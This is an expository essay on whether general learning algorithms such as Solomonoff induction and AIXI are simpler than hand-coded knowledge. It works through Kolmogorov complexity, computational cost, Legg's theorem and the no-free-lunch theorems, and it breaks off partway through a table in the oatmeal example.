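# Is General Learning Simpler Than Specialised Knowledge? Complexity Arguments and the Building of AGI

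## The claim that general learning is simpler, and how simplicity is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work people can do. Its builders can give it hand-coded knowledge, by writing facts, rules or features about each domain directly into the program, or they can write a learner, a program that improves with data. Some people argue that the learner is much simpler to build. They say a program able to learn anything might take a few hundred lines, while hand-coding perception, language and social reasoning would take enormous programs. The argument matters for estimating how far off AGI is, because a few hundred lines sounds like something a small group could write quite soon.

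A blunt version of the claim that general learning is simpler appears in the comments on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous Squark, who suspected that designing AGI from scratch is computationally intractable. One commenter told another reader that people have the difficulty backwards, and that the best general agent fits in a few hundred lines of C code. "It's non-general intelligence that's hard," the commenter wrote, especially the human kind, and gave visual object recognition, language, humour and status games as examples. The agent was a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, with limits on time and memory because no computer can run AIXI itself.

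The commenter placed AGI on a scale of generality, above a chess-playing robot and below AIXI, which makes the human mind a rather specialised device. Someone else in the thread objected that people can solve general problems even if AIXI solves them better. That label matters less than the first commenter's own list of skills, which includes seeing, talking and joking. People do all of these, so a machine that matches people must also have these hard skills. The few hundred lines help only if the agent can learn the skills from experience with resources that are practically available. The commenter omitted this learning step, which Alan Turing had included in 1950.

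### Turing's billion digits and the child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person under questioning. Near the end, he asked how to program a machine to play it well. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and thought most of the storage probably held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if the game, at least against a blind opponent, required more than 10^9 digits, half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

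Turing then estimated the labour from his own output of about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate would produce 60,000 digits a day, some 22 million a year and 1.1 billion in fifty years, provided they took no days off and, as Turing added, none of their work was thrown away. On this estimate, writing an adult mind by hand was possible but slow, and Turing wanted a quicker method.

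Turing's quicker method was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He assumed the education would take about as much work as a human child's. The commenter's claim includes the small program but omits the long course of teaching that fills the blank sheets.

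Turing offered the claim that general learning is simpler as a hope, and admitted that he had little evidence for it. In one experiment he had taught a simple child machine a few things, but he thought the method too unorthodox to count the result as a success. He left open how much the child machine should contain at the start. A builder might make it as simple as possible, or might give it a complete system of logical inference. In the second design, definitions and propositions would take up most of the memory, so the machine would start with a good deal of hand-coded knowledge.

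Turing also noted in the paper that if the teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Filling a store of a billion digits would take about a billion of them, or one every second for nearly 32 years. Turing concluded that the pupil needs other channels too, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher can give it orders. A small learner can therefore still take a very long time to fill, depending on what comes in through its inputs.

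### Kolmogorov complexity

Turing remarked that mechanism and writing are almost the same thing from a programmer's point of view. A computer stores both its program and what it has learned as binary digits (bits), so we can measure the size of both in bits. Lines of C are a less precise unit, because one line may hold a single bracket or a whole formula. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language.

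Most things have many descriptions, and the theory of program length picks out the shortest. It starts from a universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other machine once it has a description of that machine as part of its input. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed universal computer. If *U* is the computer, *p* a program and ℓ(*p*) the program's length in bits, then

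$$K_U(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A universal computer can be very small. The computer scientist John Tromp invented a minimal programming language in 2004 to make these definitions concrete, and his *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a universal machine for it in 232 bits, or 29 bytes.

The first thousand prime numbers, for example, can be stored in a table or generated by a program. They run from 2 to 7,919, and each fits in 13 bits, so a plain table takes 13,000 bits. A shorter table uses one bit for every whole number up to 7,919, with 1 for a prime and 0 for anything else, and takes just under 8,000 bits. Tromp gives a 23-character Haskell program that lists primes without end. It goes through the numbers from 2 upwards and keeps a number only if it shares no factor greater than 1 with any number already kept. Ten more characters make it stop after a thousand primes, for a total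 of 33 characters, or 264 bits, about a fiftieth of the plain table. In Tromp's own language, a program for the endless sequence takes 167 bits.

The gap widens as the list grows. A plain table of the first million primes needs 24 million bits, because the numbers are longer as well as more numerous, while the Haskell program needs three more zeros. But running the program takes more time than reading the answer from a table. To print its thousand primes, the program compares each one with all the primes before it, which takes about half a million comparisons, not counting those for the numbers it rejects.

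Primes compress this well because they follow a rule. We can prove by counting programs that most strings of bits follow no such rule. There are 2^n strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. No string needs a program much longer than itself, since a program can copy it out; in Tromp's language the overhead is 4 bits.

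Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Any working program gives an upper limit, but someone may always find a shorter one. This matters for the second half of the LessWrong claim. If people write a million lines of code to handle some part of vision, they have shown that a million lines are enough, but not that so many are needed.

### The invariance theorem and its constant

All of these lengths depend on the language. Haskell's 33 characters are no use to a machine without a Haskell compiler, and nobody counted the compiler. The invariance theorem limits how much this can matter. Take a universal computer *U* and any other description method *D*, such as another programming language. There is a constant *c*, which depends on *D* but not on the object, such that for every object *x*

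$$K_U(x) \le K_D(x) + c.$$

The proof is to write an interpreter for *D* as a program for *U*, put it in front of the shortest *D*-program for *x*, and run the whole thing on *U*. The constant is the length of the interpreter. For example, Tromp gives an interpreter for Brainfuck, a tiny language with eight commands, that takes 829 bits in a version of Tromp's language that works on bytes. If an *n*-bit Brainfuck program can produce an output, a program of roughly *n* + 829 bits in Tromp's language can produce it too.

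An 829-bit difference is negligible for an object of a billion bits, but it can be most of the measured length of a short program, and here it is five times the length of the 167-bit program for the primes. Suppose program A is 500 bits shorter than program B in one language, and that an interpreter in either direction takes about 800 bits. Changing languages can then lengthen A's shortest form by 800 bits and shorten B's by 800, so the theorem guarantees that A stays shorter only if its original lead was more than 1,600 bits. With a lead of 500, the order may reverse. If two people disagree about which of their learners is simpler, and each learner is a few hundred lines long, the disagreement may come from their choice of programming languages.

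The commenter's comparison is safer than that. Three hundred lines of thirty characters come to 72,000 bits, and Turing's billion digits are about fourteen thousand times as many. No ordinary change of language would close that gap, but a designer could close it by contriving a language in which one short command stands for an entire vision system. The theorem would still hold, because an interpreter for that language would have to contain the vision system.

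Choosing a programming language in which the right programs are short requires already knowing something about those programs, and that knowledge is then built into the language and left out of the programs' measured length. This is a problem for a suggestion in the LessWrong thread that a clever choice of language would deal with the constant, provided one knew which language to use. For agents, the choice can affect behaviour as well as code length. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI has no known invariance theorem of its own, and they describe choices of universal machine that make it misbehave drastically.

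### Five things that "simple" can mean

The table of primes was longer than the program but quicker to use. A learning system has more parts, so it can be simple in more ways. Training a neural network adjusts a large set of numbers called weights, and the trained system is the learner as it stands after training, including its weights. There are five quantities to distinguish, and Turing touched on all of them in 1950, with the notebook's filled pages in place of weights.

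| Quantity | What it counts | In Turing's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the learner's code | Bits of program before any data arrive | Little enough to program easily, Turing hoped |
| Amount of training data | Everything the learner takes in | About what a human child's education supplies |
| Size of the weights | Bits that training has set | Up to about a billion binary digits of store |
| Running time | Steps of computation, in training and in use | The machines of 1950 were probably fast enough |
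| Effort to find the program | Human work or computer search before the code exists | Several child machines, tried and improved in turn |

A system can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. As a reader in the same thread observed, programs that solve the logic puzzle 3-SAT can be tiny and still take exponential time in the worst case. The crudest of them tries every combination of true and false, which for a hundred variables means about 10^30 combinations.

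Short code isn't necessarily easy to find. There are about 2 × 10^50 strings of 167 bits, so nobody would find Tromp's program for the primes by trying them all. Tromp wrote it using his understanding of primes. Turing expected builders of child machines to work in a similar way, tracing a weakness to its cause and fixing it, which ought to be faster than evolution's random mutations. A builder can also stop at any program that works, whether or not it is the shortest, as the reader who brought up 3-SAT also said. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a poor guide to effort, since a long program may be routine work for people who understand the domain, while it may take decades for someone to think of a short one.

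Code, data and weights have a tighter relation. Anyone who has the learner's code and the training data can run the training again and get the same trained system, if the data include any random numbers that the training used. Up to a constant, then,

$$K(\text{trained system}) \le \ell(\text{learner}) + \ell(\text{data}).$$

Suppose the learner is 72,000 bits of C and the trained system has a billion bits that no shorter program can produce. The data must then supply nearly all of the billion. A short learner moves the work of writing down language or humour from the programmer to whoever or whatever produces the data, without making either subject simpler. This may be a great advantage if the data already exist and a disadvantage if they do not.

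The LessWrong claim is about the first row of the table, since "a few hundred lines" is the length of a learner's code. The commenter gave no figure for data, weights or running time. Seeing and joking are described as "extremely hard to code", which is about effort, so the claim compares the length of one program with the effort of writing another. The claim is plausible if both are measured by length, though nobody knows the shortest program for human vision. Comparing effort makes the claim harder to support, because someone has to find the few hundred lines, run them in a reasonable time, and supply whatever a person knows about faces, grammar and status that the code leaves out.

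## Theory: short programs that learn any computable pattern

The few hundred lines of C in the LessWrong comment derive from a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction takes every program that reproduces the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions of what comes next. Its definition fits in two lines of mathematics, and it learns any pattern that a computer can generate. This is the best formal support for the claim that general learning is simple.

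### Solomonoff induction

Suppose someone feeds a universal computer *U* with coin flips in place of a program. Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program turns up about once in a thousand attempts and a 20-bit program about once in a million. The Solomonoff prior *M*(*x*) is the probability that the machine's output then begins with the string *x*. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, write it as

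$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the asterisk stands for any continuation. To find the probability that the next symbol is *b*, divide the prior of the longer string *xb* by the prior of the string already seen:

$$M(b\mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}.$$

We can work through a toy version with four programs by hand. The programs' lengths are arbitrary, and a real calculation would include every program.

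| Program | Length | Share of probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 3 bits | 64/512 | 000000… |
| Repeat 01 | 5 bits | 16/512 | 010101… |
| Repeat 011 | 6 bits | 8/512 | 011011… |
| Print 0101, then 1 for ever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 010111… |

All four programs start with 0, so a first 0 rules nothing out. At the second bit, the shortest program prints 0 and the others print 1. The shortest program has 64 of the 89 parts and the others have 25, so the probability of a 1 is 25/89, or 28%. If the second bit is 1, the shortest program is ruled out. Of the 25 parts left, 17 belong to programs that print 0 next, so the probability of a 0 is 68%. After 010, only "repeat 01" and the nine-bit program remain, and both print 1 next. They differ at the fifth bit, where "repeat 01" has 16 of the 17 remaining parts, so the probability of a 0 is 94%. Both programs fit the first four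 bits perfectly, so the preference for "repeat 01" comes entirely from its shorter length.

Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge quickly. Let μ be the true source of the data, which may be random as long as a program can compute its probabilities. Take the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of each symbol, and add these up over the whole infinite sequence. The expected total has a limit:

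$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\sum_{x_t}\big(M(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

where *x*_t is the symbol at step *t*, *x*_<t stands for all the symbols before it, and *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. The left side has infinitely many terms and the right side is a fixed number, so the errors have to die away. In the toy example, if the source really is "repeat 01", the total comes to about 1.25, against a limit of 3.47 for a five-bit program.

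Counting whole mistakes makes the reason easier to see. Suppose the source is a program of *N* bits with no randomness, and the predictor always bets on the likelier bit. Each wrong bet eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining probability. The total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^−*N*, because the true program is never eliminated, so the predictor makes at most *N* wrong bets. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of a program that generates films. However long the film runs, the number of mistakes stays below the length of the shortest such program.

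The limit grows with the complexity of the source. For a source of a billion bits, Turing's estimate for an adult mind, the limit is nearly 700 million. Even the ideal learner may therefore need a lot of data before it predicts a complicated subject well.

### Why nobody can run it

Computing *M*(*x*) exactly requires knowing which programs will ever print *x*. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them. There are also infinitely many programs to try. Limiting the programs' length, running time and output gives a version that a computer can run, which approaches *M* as the limits rise.

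No program can eventually learn every computable sequence, as Solomonoff induction does. Sterkenburg (2026) shows this in *Solomonoff Induction* with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor *P*, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, at each step running *P* on the bits so far and writing down a bit to which *P* gives a probability of one half or less. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable, yet *P* never learns it.

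Strictly, then, no program learns every computable pattern, though the definition of *M* is short. Running more programs for longer steadily raises an estimate of *M* towards its true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, and the ratio can rise or fall as they improve. There is no general way to tell how far off the prediction still is when the calculation stops.

### AIXI

AIXI adds actions to Solomonoff induction. In each cycle the agent performs an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its choice at time *t*, looking *m* steps ahead, as

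$$a_t^{*} = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})=o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's. Each *q* is a program that might be the agent's world. Given the agent's actions, it prints all the observations and rewards so far, followed by one possible future. The square bracket is the total reward in that future. Each sum over *o* and *r* averages across what the world might do next, and each "max" picks the best action at that point, assuming the agent will keep choosing well. The "arg max" at the front returns the action to take now.

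Veness and colleagues show that the limit of *K*(μ) ln 2 also holds in this setting for any sequence of actions. The limit covers only predictions about the results of actions the agent takes, so the agent could still be wrong about what is behind a door it never opens.

AIXI relies on the same uncomputable sum, so nobody can run it either. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of the theory, Hutter explains that the theory is elegant because it separates the efficient use of data from the efficient use of computing time. His example is RSA, a common encryption method. The instructions for breaking an RSA message are short (factor the public key, then decrypt), so AIXI has very little to learn and needs little data. But carrying them out means finding the prime factors of an enormous number, which is extremely slow.

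Hutter argues that intelligence can in theory be condensed into a few formulas, because AIXI is simple and seems to serve every need. This contradicts the old belief that intelligence needs many methods and much explicit knowledge. But Hutter accepts that, in practice, builders should supply special-purpose algorithms from the start to reduce the computing required. This is a large concession, because a version of AIXI practical enough to run would contain some of the hand-coded knowledge that a program of a few hundred lines leaves out.

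### AIXItl and its cost

AIXItl is Hutter's version for a finite machine, and it considers only programs of at most *l* bits that answer within *t* steps per cycle. In each cycle, every candidate program has to produce an action and an estimate of the reward to come. A program could win every time by estimating an enormous reward, so Hutter admits only programs for which there is a mathematical proof that they never overrate themselves. The agent then works like this:

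1. Write out every string of *l*_P bits, where *l*_P is a limit on the length of proofs, and check whether it proves that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that pass.
2. Throw away any program longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps. A program that has not answered by then counts as estimating zero.
4. Perform the action that comes with the highest estimate, take in the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

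AIXItl's estimate is guaranteed to be at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. If some program of *l* bits can do human intellectual work in *t* steps per cycle, and can justify its choices in this way, AIXItl will match it. The LessWrong commenter was right about the length of the agent's own code, which stays short because only the three limits in it change. Its length grows with their logarithms, so raising *l* from a thousand bits to a billion adds only some tens of bits.

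Each cycle takes about 2^*l* × *t* steps. With a limit of 1,000 bits, enough for four thirty-character lines of C, there are about 10^301 possible strings. If each candidate ran for a single step, on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, one action would take about 10^283 seconds, or 3 × 10^275 years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a computer twice as fast could handle only one more bit in the same time. For Turing's billion bits, 2^*l* has about 300 million digits.

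Finding the proofs takes even more computation. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program, and the search through proofs takes about *l*_P² × 2^*l*_P steps. With proofs of 10,000 bits, the agent would have to check some 10^3010 strings before its first action. Hutter calls the factor 2^*l* "unreasonably large" and lists other weaknesses. A program may act well without being able to prove that it does. The agent may also switch programs in the middle of a task, like a new player taking over someone else's chess game.

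### Is AIXItl only brute-force search?

Readers of *Computation complexity of AGI design* disagreed about whether AIXItl is anything more than brute force. One critic suggested replacing its name with "brute-force search". Hutter's theorem would then mean that nothing beats brute force at general problem solving, which should alarm anyone trained in computer science, because brute force is almost never the best method for a real problem. The critic thought the theorem held only because Hutter took general problem solving to mean solving problems about which the agent knows nothing in advance, and where one wrong answer gives no hint about the next. Real problems have structure, the critic argued, so an agent built to take account of the second law of thermodynamics, for instance, would do better than AIXItl.

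A defender replied that AIXItl is "a true self-optimizing search", not a brute-force search through solutions, and that AIXI itself specifies no algorithm. The critic answered that Solomonoff induction lists every program and tests it, which computer scientists call brute force. The defender said this was brute force only in the trivial sense that all search is. Squark, who wrote the original post, estimated the slow-down as two to the power of the length of a program that emulates a human brain. The reply, which gave no alternative formula, was that the factor is large but does not have this form.

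Hutter's work supports the critic and Squark on how much computation is needed. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the search for proofs as "blind exhaustive search" and likens running all programs to typing monkeys. Hutter counts the rule for selecting the best program as the new part. Even the paper the defender cited, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), includes the factor 2^*l*.

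But the critic misdescribed the theory. Solomonoff's prior is far from flat, because short programs start with larger shares of the probability. Each observation then eliminates some of the remaining programs, as in the toy example. AIXItl finds a program by brute force, but the program it finds may be a clever one. Hutter also notes that a teacher can give the agent useful knowledge about the world by presenting it as data in the first few cycles.

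### Monte-Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues built an agent based on AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation, replacing the two parts of AIXI that require heavy computation, planning and learning. The agent plans with Monte-Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones. It learns with context-tree weighting, which considers a smaller family of models instead of all programs. Each model is a tree that predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. The method gives simpler trees more weight and averages over the whole family in one efficient calculation.

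They tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules. In Tiger, the agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a pot of gold, by listening for a sound that is right 85% of the time. In the extended version, it must also stand up before it can open a door. The opponent in noughts and crosses moves at random, and the one in rock-paper-scissors always repeats rock after winning with it. Kuhn poker uses three cards. For eight of the games, the table gives the agent's score and the experience and search time it needed to play at or near the best possible level.

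| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
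| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

One agent mastered eight games with no built-in knowledge of them, which is evidence that a general design can work. It also matched or beat two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. But it needed a lot of experience, taking five million cycles to learn a poker game played with only a King, a Queen and a Jack.

The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. A full search four moves ahead would cover up to 2^104 futures, about 2 × 10^31, but the agent used only 500 samples per move. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts when a power pill made them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

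They also published their code. A user who tried it reported a compiled program of about 3 megabytes, or 24 million bits, nearly all of it from fast mathematical libraries, so this is a very loose upper limit on the agent's length. The same user doubted that a century of faster chips would let the agent tell two faces apart. Veness thought the extra computing power would improve the agent significantly, but agreed about images. He said that more computing power would never bring the agent's family of models anywhere near the full power of Solomonoff induction. From a reasonable amount of data, the agent can learn only very simple structure, and where there is no such structure it does little better than learning by rote.

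### Training neural networks to imitate the ideal

Later researchers have tried to approximate Solomonoff induction with neural networks. One way, based on the coin-flip definition of *M*, is to run random programs and train a network to predict their output. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the predictions would approach those of *M*. Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a seven-instruction variant of Brainfuck. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols and trained each network on 64 million sequences.

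Larger networks predicted better. In a separate test, on sources for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor, the largest transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) matched it. Transformers trained on the random programs also did slightly better on algorithmic tasks they had not practised, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers did worse when tested on sequences four times as long as those in training. The training data are also a limitation. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance of sampling one that does is tiny, and Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that human writing fits the tasks people care about much better. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal method for learning which programs to favour, but it is uncomputable, as is the original Solomonoff induction.

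A trained network only approximates the ideal, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much that matters. Let η be the network's excess loss, in bits, compared with the ideal predictor. Averaged over all sources, with simple ones counting for more, the extra prediction error is at most η ln 2, which is tiny if η is tiny. For a single source of complexity *K*, the total error can grow in proportion to

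$$K + \eta\,2^{K}.$$

With an excess loss of a thousandth of a bit and a source of only 30 bits, the second term is about a million. It is this large because a network can guess at random after a very unusual opening and hardly raise its average loss. If a source always begins with that opening, the network will guess at random for a long time.

This is a problem for skills such as language and humour, if they are as complicated as the LessWrong commenter believed. A prior that favours short programs gives complicated sources almost no probability, so a good average score guarantees very little about them. Li and Teng propose adding more of the neglected subject to the training data. If it makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the second term falls to roughly η/λ, however rare the subject was before. With a 1% share and the same excess loss, the term is roughly a tenth. The guarantee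 then depends on someone choosing and supplying the right data.

Some researchers think language models trained on human text already approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) defends this view. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) argues for the related view that learning to predict the next word across many tasks also trains a network to infer which task it faces, much as a Bayesian would.

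Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the idea, which they tested on 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion weights. Their test uses the fact that a mixture of predictors that gives a simple symbol-counting method a 10% share can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind that method. On digit sequences from small programs, every model exceeded this limit within 24 symbols. The best was 4.5 bits behind and the median 36.5. Over 256 symbols, the three closest models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the counting method a share below 1%, while others kept falling further behind. The result therefore counts clearly against the idea for most of these models, but less clearly for the best ones. All the models tested are small by the standards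 of late 2026.

Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much in any case. Any computable learner counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal computer and limits. And because Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor, the approximation loses the one property that made Solomonoff induction attractive, its success on all computable sequences. A real learner instead has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that makes it prefer some explanations of its data to others. Sterkenburg would rather researchers study that bias directly and find out which kinds of data it suits.

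## Theory: how simple a powerful general learner can be

Putnam argued that any predictor a computer can run will fail on some computable sequence. That sequence is about as simple as the predictor, so a small learner's failures aren't limited to enormously complicated sequences that people may not care about. Legg used this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) to prove that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex too. This seems to refute the claim that the best general agent fits in a few hundred lines of C, so we need to know what the extra length is for.

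### A sequence that defeats any predictor

Let *P* be any program that reads a finite string of bits and always returns a guess at the next one, however long it takes. Putnam's recipe runs *P* on the bits written so far, writes down the opposite of its guess, and repeats this for ever. The recipe consists of *P* and a few instructions that flip each answer, and those instructions have the same length whatever *P* is. If we call the sequence ω_P and the fixed length *c*, then

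$$K(\omega_P) \le K(P) + c.$$

Suppose *P* guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The recipe then produces the simple pattern 101010…. A programmer could repair *P* by making it guess the bit from two places back, with 0 for the first two guesses. The repaired predictor makes only one mistake on 101010…, but the recipe now produces 11001100…, and the repaired predictor gets every bit of that wrong. Any further repair makes a new program, and the recipe produces a sequence that the new program always gets wrong.

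Putnam published the argument in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg explains, Putnam held that such a logic should eventually detect every computable pattern and that a computer should be able to carry it out, but no method can meet both conditions.

### From one failure to a minimum length

We can say that *P* learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes on it. Suppose *P* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It never learns ω_P, so ω_P must have a complexity above *n*. Putting this together with the first inequality gives

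$$n < K(\omega_P) \le K(P) + c, \quad\text{so}\quad K(P) > n - c.$$

This result, Legg's theorem, holds even if *P* has unlimited data. It also applies to agents that act to gain rewards, because they have to predict the results of their actions.

Three hundred lines of C come to about 72,000 bits, so there is some source of little more than 72,000 bits that a learner of that size will never learn to predict. A predictor that is certain to learn every source of up to a billion bits, Turing's figure for an adult mind, must itself be about a billion bits long. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) concluded in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that there is "no hope" for a learning algorithm that people can implement and that can learn any computable data.

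Such predictors would also be hard to find. Legg proved that, once *n* is large enough, nobody can prove of any particular program that it learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, even if it does. If such a proof existed, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the predictor it was about. The program would need only the rules of proof and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. The predictor it printed would therefore have a complexity of little more than log₂ *n*, but the theorem requires about *n*. Legg puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable rules of proof, and expects that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

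### What the extra length contains

The theorem applies only to predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity. A short predictor can still learn particular sequences that are far more complex than it is. For example, a sequence might repeat the same billion random bits forever. Any program that prints this sequence has to contain those bits in some form. But a few lines of code can learn it by finding the shortest block whose repetition fits everything so far and predicting that it will keep repeating. This predictor gets about half of the first billion bits wrong and very few after that. It learns the bits from the data, so its code doesn't need to contain them.

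This is the relevant case for faces and grammar, since data contain plenty of evidence about both. By contrast, Legg proved that for any *n* there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn, and noted that the information these predictors lack must be impossible to get by observing the sequence.

A predictor that Legg designed to match the theorem shows what this information might be. It learns every sequence up to complexity *n* and is only slightly longer than *n* bits. After seeing *k* bits of a sequence, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel. It waits until enough of them have printed *k* + 1 bits, then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the bits seen so far.

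It is hard to know how long to wait, because no general method can determine whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print again. Legg's predictor therefore contains *h*, the number of the programs that print forever, and waits until *h* programs have printed *k* + 1 bits. At first these may include programs that later stop printing, but once *k* is large enough they are exactly the ones that print forever.

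There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) programs of up to *n* bits, so *h* takes at most *n* + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂ *n* to mark where the number ends. If *n* is a billion, the count takes about a billion bits and the marking about 60. Nearly the whole predictor is a count of programs that run forever. This count contains no facts about vision, language or humour, and would be the same whichever of them the predictor was going to learn. Legg's theorem therefore does not support hand-coding knowledge. A billion bits of rules about vision would be long enough to satisfy the inequality, but there is no reason to think they would help predict the sequences that require a predictor of that length.

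### Sources with a time limit

The number *h* is necessary only because some programs take so long to print their next bit that nobody can tell whether they ever will. Legg therefore considered sources with a time limit. From some point on, the source must print its *n*th bit within 2^n steps of starting. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence of this kind, however complex it is. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor works like this:

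1. Run every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps.
2. Keep the programs whose output matches all *n* bits and continues for at least one more.
3. Take the first of these in a fixed order, with shorter programs first, and copy its next bit.

To see why this works, let *q* be a program that prints the sequence within the limit. Once *n* is at least the length of *q* and the limit applies, the predictor always keeps *q*. Only a finite number of programs come before *q* in the order, and each can cause at most one mistake, because a program that prints a wrong bit no longer matches the data. The predictor therefore eventually stops making mistakes. Legg concludes that it settles on *q*. In fact, it may sometimes copy from an earlier program that prints the same sequence too slowly to meet the limit every time, but the bit it copies is then also correct.

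As with any predictor, a short program can still write a sequence that this one fails to predict. There is no contradiction, because that program is too slow to count as a source. To write its next bit, it has to run the predictor, which takes about 4^(*n*+1) steps, but the limit allows only 2^(*n*+1).

The limit allows a source 10^30 steps by the hundredth bit, and Legg notes that a faster-growing limit such as 2^(2^n) would also work. The sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, so nobody is likely to encounter one. A learner of a few hundred lines can therefore be fully general for practical purposes, if it has exponentially more time than its sources.

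No real learner has that advantage. If the predictor and its sources have the same time limit, Putnam's recipe works again, because flipping a bit takes almost no time and ω_P therefore takes about as long per bit as *P* does. A learner that has to answer within a second will always fail on some source that runs about as fast, and anyone with a copy of the learner and a similar computer could generate that source. Whether such sources occur in nature is an empirical question.

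### The no-free-lunch theorems

People who think that each domain needs its own hand-built method more often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. These concern a learner's accuracy and say nothing about its length. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. Let *X* be a finite set of things to classify and *Y* a finite set of labels. Choose the true labelling at random, with every possible labelling equally likely. Show a learning algorithm the true labels for part of *X* and let it guess the rest. Whatever the algorithm, the expected proportion of wrong guesses is

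$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}.$$

With two labels this is a half, the same as tossing a coin. The result holds because choosing among all labellings with equal probability is the same as rolling a fair die to label each thing separately, so the labels the algorithm has seen give no information about the others.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each day's outcome from those of the days before. The table counts the mistakes of two opposite rules, both of which guess T on the first day.

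| History | Guess the same as yesterday | Guess the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
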